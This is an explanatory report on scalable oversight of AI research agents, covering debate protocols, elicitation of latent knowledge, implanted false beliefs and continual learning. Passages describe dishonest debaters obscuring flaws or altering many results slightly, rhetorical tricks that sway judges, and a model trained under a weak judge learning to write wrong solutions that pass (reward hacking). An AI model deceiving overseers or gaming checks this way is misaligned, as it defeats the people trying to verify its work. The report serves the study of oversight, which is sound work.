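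Christiano considered texts of trillions of words that a model would produce piece by piece, with AI systems debating the relevant passages before a human judge. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he had mostly moved away from this approach. He expected Z to be about the size of the network itself, and worried that it would have to look a lot like the network's weights for the method to compete with ordinary training.

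Barnes suggests using an annotated neural network instead of plain text. The annotations might state that one part detects ears and another detects fur, so that people can follow the reasoning without calculating edges by hand. But an annotation can be wrong without making the predictions for the training photographs any worse, for example if the part that detects snow is labeled "husky". A person might notice that ears and fur don't influence the answer, but it is uncertain whether people could spot such errors in a network that had learned something unfamiliar.

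A company could at least measure how much a short text leaves out. If the agent's rule is correct on 85% of new batches, and people using the text are correct on 80%, the text captures most of what the rule achieves. The company has to decide whether the extra 5 percentage points justify relying on a rule that nobody can explain.

Rare failures are a further problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader of Christiano's post, pointed out that the final model could give good answers almost all the time but very occasionally give a disastrous one. If one answer in a million is disastrous, training on 100,000 human answers would have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but a model that then answers a million questions would have about a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers and that developers would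 need other safeguards.

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and neither account reports testing it on a language model. Many practical problems also wouldn't require it. If the chemist could find the pattern by studying a few hundred records and making her own notes, that would be simpler and easier to trust.

### Compressing a body of research

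Sometimes an overseer has more research papers than it can read. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest a remedy for AI agents that do safety research, which would suit other fields, such as chemistry, equally well. From time to time, an agent would write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent would then read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the outputs a higher score, and developers could train agents to improve that score. Bowkis and colleagues call the result a compactification.

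The proposal gives the overseer a measure of how much the new outputs preserve. If an agent instead picked out the most important existing papers, she would have to trust its choice. For 500 reports on additives, a good compactification might consist of three experiments and a short explanation of why they imply most of the other results. The chemist could repeat the three experiments in a few days.

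The score is only informative when compared with how well the second agent does without the new outputs. If it predicts 85 of 100 conclusions correctly after reading them and 80 without them, it got most of the answers from general knowledge of chemistry. It would also be wise to use a model from another developer as the second agent, because two copies of the same model might both understand a phrase that means nothing to a human reader. The score would then be high even though the chemist had learned little.

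A high score also does not show that the conclusions are true. If many of the 500 reports rely on the ultraviolet measurement that registers an additive as the product, a perfect compactification will predict their false yields. The chemist is more likely to notice the error in three experiments than in 500 reports, if she measures the yield another way. Bowkis and colleagues hope that fewer outputs will also make it easier to judge how much the pieces of evidence depend on one another. However, if all the old papers share an assumption, it may carry over into the new ones without anyone stating it.

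The proposal appears in a closing list of research ideas and, like imitative generalisation and the interactive proofs, was presented without a trial on a language model. Finished research projects would make a good first test, because the overseers already know which conclusions held up. They could give one group of reviewers the original papers and another only the compactification, then compare how many false conclusions each group catches in the same time.

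## Debate when the debaters have seen evidence the judge has not

An overseer who cannot read all of an agent's evidence can ask a second AI system to read it and point out what is wrong. Debate turns this into a contest in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a simple version in which both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge, normally a person, decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

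Suppose one system tells the chemist to use the additive because it raises the yield. The other replies that the additive ruins the catalyst after 30 batches. The first then points to batches 31 to 60 in the log, where the yield did not fall. The chemist has to judge only this last point, not every argument someone might make about the additive.

Weak-to-strong training works only if the student already represents the answer. In a debate, the debaters supply the answer and the objections, which they may have learned from a recent experiment. The judge needs no latent knowledge of the answer and only has to settle the last small point in dispute. This works if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given subject.

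Debate was proposed mainly as a training method. Systems that practise debating would learn that honesty helps them win, and people could later use their answers without holding a debate each time. But an overseer can also hold a debate about a single claim, as the chemist would.

### A dispute over 1,024 measurements

Suppose the agent's log contains 1,024 yields, one for each of the 1,000 additives and 24 from runs without any. The best additive gave 77%, and the chemist wants to compare this with the average of all the runs. One debater, the proposer, says the yields add up to 71,680, an average of 70%. The other, the critic, says this total is wrong. Both debaters have the log, but the chemist has no time to read it.

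Irving and colleagues describe a method for such disputes, with counting prime numbers as the example. The proposer states a total for each half of the log, and the chemist checks that the two add up to the total the proposer claimed for the whole. If the claimed total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too. The critic picks a half whose total it says is wrong, and the proposer splits that half in the same way.

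| Round | Proposer's total for the first half | Proposer's total for the second half | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs 1–512: 36,864 | Runs 513–1,024: 34,816 | Second |
| 2 | Runs 513–768: 17,380 | Runs 769–1,024: 17,436 | Second |
| 3 | Runs 769–896: 8,725 | Runs 897–1,024: 8,711 | First |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | Run 777: 67 | Run 778: 70 | First |

After ten rounds only run 777 is left. The chemist opens the log there, finds a yield of 71%, and declares the critic the winner. She has done ten additions and read one line. If the proposer had told the truth, the critic could not have won, because the proposer's figure for any half would have matched the log. If only one of the 1,024 figures were false and she read ten lines at random instead, she would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

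She now knows that the proposer's total is wrong, but she does not know the true total. To learn it, she needs the critic to state its own total and defend it in the same way.

The method also settles only disputes about what the log contains. If the instrument mistook the additive for the product, both debaters could agree on a total that matches the log but overstates the yields. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two systems cannot usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. Settling a dispute about the chemistry therefore requires a measurement that the chemist can trust or repeat.

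Repeating a measurement is less decisive than checking a line in a log, because yields vary from run to run. With the same error rates as for a replication, the chemist needs about eight runs to settle a 2-point disagreement about an average yield, and about 125 to settle a half-point disagreement. A dishonest debater can therefore increase the number of runs needed to catch a lie by changing many results slightly.

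### When nobody can find the flaw

The critic could pick the right half because it could add up the log itself. For other questions, picking the right half is much harder. With the halving method, a judge could check a count of all the primes up to 2^200 in 200 rounds, ending with a test of whether one number is prime. But the critic would need the correct count for each range, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 steps, which no computer could finish.

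Their general result has the same limitation. They prove that debate can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer can handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

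*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed part of this assumption. Its procedures require the honest side to use a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. They also cover systems that behave randomly. The original method had difficulty with such systems because a dishonest debater could describe a simulation in which every random event was plausible but the overall outcome was extremely unlikely. However, the new procedures require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean explaining every piece of code in advance, including the pieces that nobody disputes.

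Without a full written argument, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw so well that neither debater can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest proposer says it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these ten claims is false, but it would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

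A scientific argument can have the same structure. Suppose the agent argues for the additive using a 1,000-step simulation, and the critic's own measurements show that the conclusion is wrong. At least one step must be faulty, but the critic may not know which. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

Their proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, lets the critic win without finding the flaw:

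1. The prover, which makes the claim, breaks it down into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator, which takes the critic's place, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the procedure compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probability with the person's judgement.

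In the prime example, the estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. It therefore gives each of the prover's claims a probability of 90%. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is only 10 points off and the prover earns little. Yet the estimator's probabilities taken together still imply that the number is not prime.

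Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover gains little on average against an estimator that has somewhat more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller question that its argument raises and if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the conclusion. For instance, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, this majority would remain even if almost a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, since one false step can ruin them. The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but keeps it safe.

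The first condition is hard to meet for new knowledge. An agent may have learned from its runs that the additive works but be unable to explain what happens on the catalyst's surface. The honest prover has no guarantee of winning if its argument depends on that explanation. It would do better to argue from 30 separate runs, because it can answer questions about each of them and the argument would hold without any one of them.

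The theorem also covers only the average over many questions, so it gives the chemist no guarantee about a particular verdict. It assumes that the person's final judgement is right. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is about 1,500 for three claims and about 10 billion for ten. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The paper leaves experiments with language models to later work.

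### Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

In 2018 there were no AI systems much more capable than people to test debate on, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a stand-in for greater ability. If an overseer's problem is that the model has seen information they haven't, this setup matches it more closely than a test with more capable debaters would.

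Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, could not see the image. Each debater named a digit, and the two then took turns revealing pixels, which they could not misreport. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable. The judge picked from ten digits in the first test and only two in the second, but the liar counted as the winner if any of nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar could change the digit it had named, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4%.

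*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human participants, using hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In each debate, two debaters who had the whole story argued for different answers. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, totalling at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

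For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. However, this form of consultancy is a harsh baseline, since a company would probably not keep an agent that was wrong half the time.

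The mistakes also had different causes. In 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the errors in consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert would presumably do better. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at either role.

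Later experiments with language models had clearer results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right passage. This makes the experiments a less impressive test of whether weak judges can oversee stronger models, but the chemist needs exactly this help with her log.

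A more recent study found that style can influence a judge who has not seen the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story they had not read. The AI debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

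The study used only four stories, and its estimates for individual tricks were too imprecise to show that any one of them worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. But a system trained to win debates would similarly search for tricks that work. The chemist can partly protect herself by crediting only statements that cite a line number in the log.

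### When the judge lacks skill

The results are weaker when the judge has the evidence but cannot assess it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, compared debate with consultancy on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone when the debaters had no hidden information.

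Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge could see the whole task. One system proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. For three of the five pairs of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mostly because they stopped accepting wrong answers. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.

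Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company can test for both conditions cheaply by giving the critic and the judge 50 old claims it already knows to be true or false and comparing how many each gets right. It could also save money by asking for a single critique, since removing the later rebuttals did not measurably affect the judges in this study.

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that few non-specialists know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for different statements, and human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, while consultancy brought no improvement. Groups of judges reached 65.3%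 when they voted and more confident judges' votes counted for more.

The two human experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap between 57.6% and the 84% that Michael and colleagues found, but one difference is probably important. The judges of the science-fiction stories saw genuine quotations, while the debaters in the newer study had no hidden text to quote. A layperson comparing two fluent accounts of mirror life therefore had little to check them against.

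Debate did not reliably help AI judges. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that drop. A company that replaces the chemist with a cheaper model should therefore test that model as a judge first.

Nearly all these studies used debate to check answers, not to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. When the judge also saw a critic's arguments, it remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for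 a model trained with an answer key.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a PGR of 45%. But they measure the gap from the model trained without a critic, so their figure is not comparable with those from weak-to-strong training, which start from the supervisor's own score. The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether the solution was right or wrong. This matters for the safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), which relies on such training to make a system honest.

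### When both debaters learned from the same faulty experiment

In all these experiments, at least one debater had evidence for the right answer or could work it out. Suppose instead that both of the company's debaters learned about the additive from the same 1,000 ultraviolet readings. If the additive absorbs the same light as the product, both debaters will believe in a gain that does not exist. They may then have nothing to debate because they give the same answer.

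The company could order one of them to argue that the additive does nothing. That debater would have a reason to look for weaknesses, and might suggest that the instrument had confused the two substances. But it would be arguing against its own belief, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that this would make it less persuasive. The chemist also couldn't tell this true objection from invented ones until somebody weighed the product.

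Research on AI agents that discuss a question without a judge supports this concern. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied panels of three agents that ran on one model and shared the same documents. Such agents can point out details that the others overlooked, but they cannot supply a missing source. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents with the same context changed their answer in only about 5% of turns, even when the panel mixed models from different families. The questions came from opinion surveys, so agents might change their answers more often on scientific questions. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), discussion was only slightly more accurate than a vote taken beforehand, but it increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. The chemist should therefore not treat agreement between her debaters as a second piece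 of evidence.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving the agents different information, though it does not test this directly. For the additive, one debater could receive the ultraviolet readings and the other could receive the weights of purified product from a few new runs, so that they would have a real disagreement to explain. The judge should also reward a debater who shows that the evidence cannot settle the question, as Irving and colleagues advise.

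### When only one debater has the data

If instead only the proposer can read the log, the halving method still runs, but the critic has to pick halves blindly. If the proposer has falsified a single run, the critic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up at that run. For the chemist, this is much like consultancy, except that the critic appears to be scrutinizing the proposer's claims. Irving and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one debater is stronger, because it may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

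The experiments with hidden texts and images gave both debaters the same material, so they do not show how often a judge would go wrong here. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from groups of three agents that discussed questions and then voted. On one dataset, correctly informing one agent gave the group 48–81% of the benefit of informing all three, while misinforming one did only 25–28% of the damage of misinforming all three. True information therefore spread more easily than false information, though the difference was smaller on another dataset and absent for one model. A lone misinformed agent still persuaded some of the others, and a simple majority vote protected against it at least as well as discussion did.

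The obvious remedy is to give the critic the log. If the company cannot share it, for instance because it contains a customer's secrets, the critic can ask for particular lines, and the chemist can count every refusal against the proposer. The critic can also, without seeing the log, ask the chemist to measure something that would come out differently if the proposer were wrong, such as the weight of the purified product.

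## Eliciting knowledge that later training has put into the weights

Suppose the company cannot give the critic the log because it fine-tuned the agent's model on the laboratory's results and then deleted the raw files to save space. The yield with the successful additive now exists only in the updated weights. It has become latent knowledge, so elicitation may be useful again.

Some systems also acquire latent knowledge that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. If the company trained its agent this way, with the yield as the score, the agent might learn to add a particular salt whenever the solvent is damp, even though no file mentions this rule.

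Without a log to read, the overseer can recover a fact only if training stored it in a form the model can use and later training did not make it too hard to elicit. Her method must also elicit that fact and not something else the model learned.

### How well training stores a new fact

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that can use this fact should infer that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

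Some models were trained on each fact only as the same statement in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples of it, including rewordings, questions with answers, and statements of its consequences. Models trained on the repeated statements often recited the fact without answering the question. The share of their answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples.

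After learning twenty facts in a row, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. The difference depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, they taught a model one fact and then ten more. The model correctly answered about 8% of questions on the first fact if the ten came as repeated statements, and about 46% if they came as varied examples, however it had learned the first one. The company could therefore lose access to the additive result by training the model months later on repeated statements about something unrelated.

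A model can still retain a trace of a fact it no longer uses. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which measures how likely the model is to produce that sentence. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements of a fact ended up failing every question about it, but the median case kept 69% of the original rise in log-probability. The chemist could write "this additive raises the yield" for each of the 1,000 additives and compare the log-probabilities before and after the update. She could do this only because she already knows which 1,000 sentences to test.

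These models had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the invented facts contradicted common knowledge, so a larger model might retain ordinary laboratory results better. Facts that a model already partly knows are also easier to teach, so a result that surprises the chemist will probably take longer to learn. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learning the codes of medical terms finished learning those it already partly represented after about 10 passes through the data, but was still learning the others through pass 20.

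*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that further pretraining on a large body of new text improved five of six models' answers about events after their original cutoff. The average gain was modest, at 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model represents a result just because the result was in its training data.

### AlexNet and DINO

Once a fact is in the weights, the overseer can try weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that comes fairly close to this situation, because the student used DINO, a network that had learned from images without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

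AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. The researchers froze DINO's network and trained a linear probe on its features to predict AlexNet's labels, then tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet classified 56.6% of these correctly, and the probe classified 64.2% correctly. A probe trained on the correct labels, which served as the ceiling, reached 74.9%.

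PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

With a weaker version of DINO, the student scored 60.7% and the ceiling was 63.7%. The student gained only 4.1 points over AlexNet, but the PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because the ceiling was much closer to AlexNet's score.

Pretraining leakage cannot explain these gains, because DINO was trained without category labels. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model acquired without human labels. But DINO's features separated many of the categories before AlexNet labelled anything, which the misfit bound requires for a gain. AlexNet, the supervisor, had also learned from human labels, so it had some information about every category.

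In the company's case, the chemist would take AlexNet's place and label additives by guesswork. Her guesses would have to be right often enough to point the model towards yields. The kind of errors she makes also matters. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students recovered well, because the errors had no pattern to learn. They also made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion, and the average PGR in ordinary training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

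An updated model might be able to copy the chemist almost as easily. If the company included her memos in the training data, the model could learn to predict what she thinks of each additive. Training it on her labels might then elicit her opinions instead of the laboratory's results.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Elicitation can also work without labels from the overseer. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself, without human games. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

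Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and selecting one over others. The researchers searched for the simplest direction along which the selected continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. For some concepts they reversed the comparison, because a good plan may avoid something. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to find concepts it had learned late in training.

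Most of the directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for these concepts consistently better than human games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

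Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
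| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. This is encouraging, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. All four received the teaching, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved through practice alone, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

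The study is still the best evidence that people can learn something from a network that the network did not learn from people. The chemist could borrow part of the method by having the updated model and a copy saved before the update each choose an additive for several hundred reactions, then studying the reactions where their choices differ. If most of these involve damp solvents, she could test whether the update taught the model something about them.

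She would need to know enough chemistry to see the pattern, just as the study needed some of the best chess players in the world. She also faces a problem that did not arise with AlphaZero, which never learned from a wrong result because the rules of chess determine who won each game.

### Elicitation without a supervisor

For language models, researchers have tried to remove the supervisor by letting the model produce its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

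score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label when it sees all the others, and α sets how much this counts toward the score. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

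On standard tasks, fine-tuning on the method's labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Accuracy at checking mathematics answers was 77.0% with the method's labels and 78.1% with correct ones. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. In another task, identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, the method was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for people.

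Wen and colleagues then designed a task to make the method fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that contained the word "sun" and used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. Llama 70B could easily recognise the word but did not associate it with good poetry. The method can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses for the task.

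This is a serious limit for a newly learned fact. A labelling of 1,000 additives scores well if each label helps to predict the others. If the effective additives share a chemical group, the model may find the pattern. But if one additive works for a reason the others don't share, their labels give almost no help in predicting its label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods use the pretrained model as their prior, the starting assumption about which answers are likely. They may therefore favour answers that fit general chemistry over a surprising measurement.

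*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later reported further difficulties, found in tests on datasets built to have three problems that standard benchmarks lack. All three problems could arise with the additives.

- Something other than truth may be more salient. The researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but most methods picked up their political leaning. Adding a line in which a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions also made performance worse. The chemist's known opinions could have the same effect.
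- Nearly all the examples may have the same answer. One dataset contained computer commands of which 99% were safe. If 10 of the 1,000 additives work, 99% of the correct labels are "no".
- Some questions may have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements to see whether methods would be less confident about the latter. The company would want the same caution about additives that nobody tested.

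None of the methods was reliable on any of the three problems. They included probes trained on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that they would also work on hard ones. Burns and colleagues had found a similar limit in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved results on average but not on the hardest puzzles. Canavan and colleagues also combined several methods, which helped only partly. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and newer models might do better. Even so, the company should assume that a method can fail without any visible sign.

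It can check this if it kept the raw files for some of the results, say 50. It can run the method on questions about those 50 and see how many reported results the method recovers before using it on the results whose files are gone.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

The chemist might question the updated model without any special method and see whether it keeps to its answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to such questioning after researchers deliberately gave them false facts. They say that a model believes a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

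Researchers compared three ways of implanting facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of particular weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. One of the 24 facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

Models trained on the documents drew inferences from most of the facts. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked whether its answers were consistent with the false temperature. Prompting also led to these inferences, but direct edits rarely did. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases, which is consistent with the later results on varied examples.

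The trained models also kept most of these beliefs when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that models abandoned beliefs from a prompt more readily than trained ones when challenged.

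Beliefs that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The chemist should therefore ask about the additive in several different ways, including tasks that never mention the claim. If the answers agree, she has good evidence of what the model believes. She shouldn't treat the model's persistence in the claim as evidence that the additive works, since these models also persisted in false claims.

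### What probes can read

A probe examines a model's activations instead of its answers. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false general-knowledge statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. After the model was fine-tuned on documents, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false.

The researchers then ran a test that was harder for the false facts to pass. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had not trained it on, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events slightly before it.

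The probes missed claims about recent events, which are the ones most like a new laboratory result. Nothing in the pretraining data contradicts these claims, and the model found many of them plausible even before the extra training. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probes partly picked up on wording typical of the synthetic documents.

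*Imprint Reader* (2026) proposes reading the change in the weights instead. It trains many temporary copies of a model, each on a single known fact or behaviour, and keeps the resulting weight changes. A second model, the reader, learns to describe what each change contains. The questions give no hint of the content, so the reader has to find the answer in the weights. This would suit an overseer who does not know what to ask about. However, an update from a real laboratory would mix thousands of results, which is probably much harder to read than a single fact.

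### When the experiment was wrong

All these methods can at best recover what the model believes. Suppose the additive's apparent gain was only a false ultraviolet reading, and the company trained the model on many forms of the claim that the gain was real. The model would then recommend the additive, plan experiments around it and defend it when the chemist objected, and a probe would probably classify the claim as true.

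Training can remove the instrument's random errors when many additives share a pattern, because the model may learn the pattern and ignore the noise, as the students did with randomly flipped labels. But the ultraviolet error affects every additive that absorbs the same light, so the model will learn it as if it were a real pattern.

The company would not find the problem by checking against its surviving files either. Suppose those files report 50 gains, but weighing the purified product later confirms only 40. A method that recovers all 50 from the weights has worked perfectly, but 10 of the gains it returns are false. A PGR calculated from the same readings would be equally misleading, because the labels treated as correct would contain the instrument's errors.

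The chemist can ask the updated model which instrument measured the yield, and if it answers truthfully, she will know to weigh the product. But the model can answer only if its training examples included that information. The company should therefore record the instrument and method in every training example and keep the raw files.

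## Systems that keep learning after release

Continual learning is learning that continues after release and persists in stored notes or in the model's weights. It lets an agent build on its own experiments, but it can also preserve the agent's mistakes and make old test results misleading. For example, a chemist might test her agent's reliability in March. If the agent writes notes to itself every evening, or the company trains it on each week's results, she will be using a different system by June.

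### How deployed systems learn

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort learning after release into three levels by what changes (*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, 2026). They include learning within a single session, although the system loses what it learned when the session ends.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Use in 2026 | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
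| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Widespread in chatbots and agents | The saved session |
| Storage-based | Notes, files or a database | Across sessions | Widespread, for instance as chatbot memory | The notes |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Mostly research | The training examples, but not what the model learned from them |

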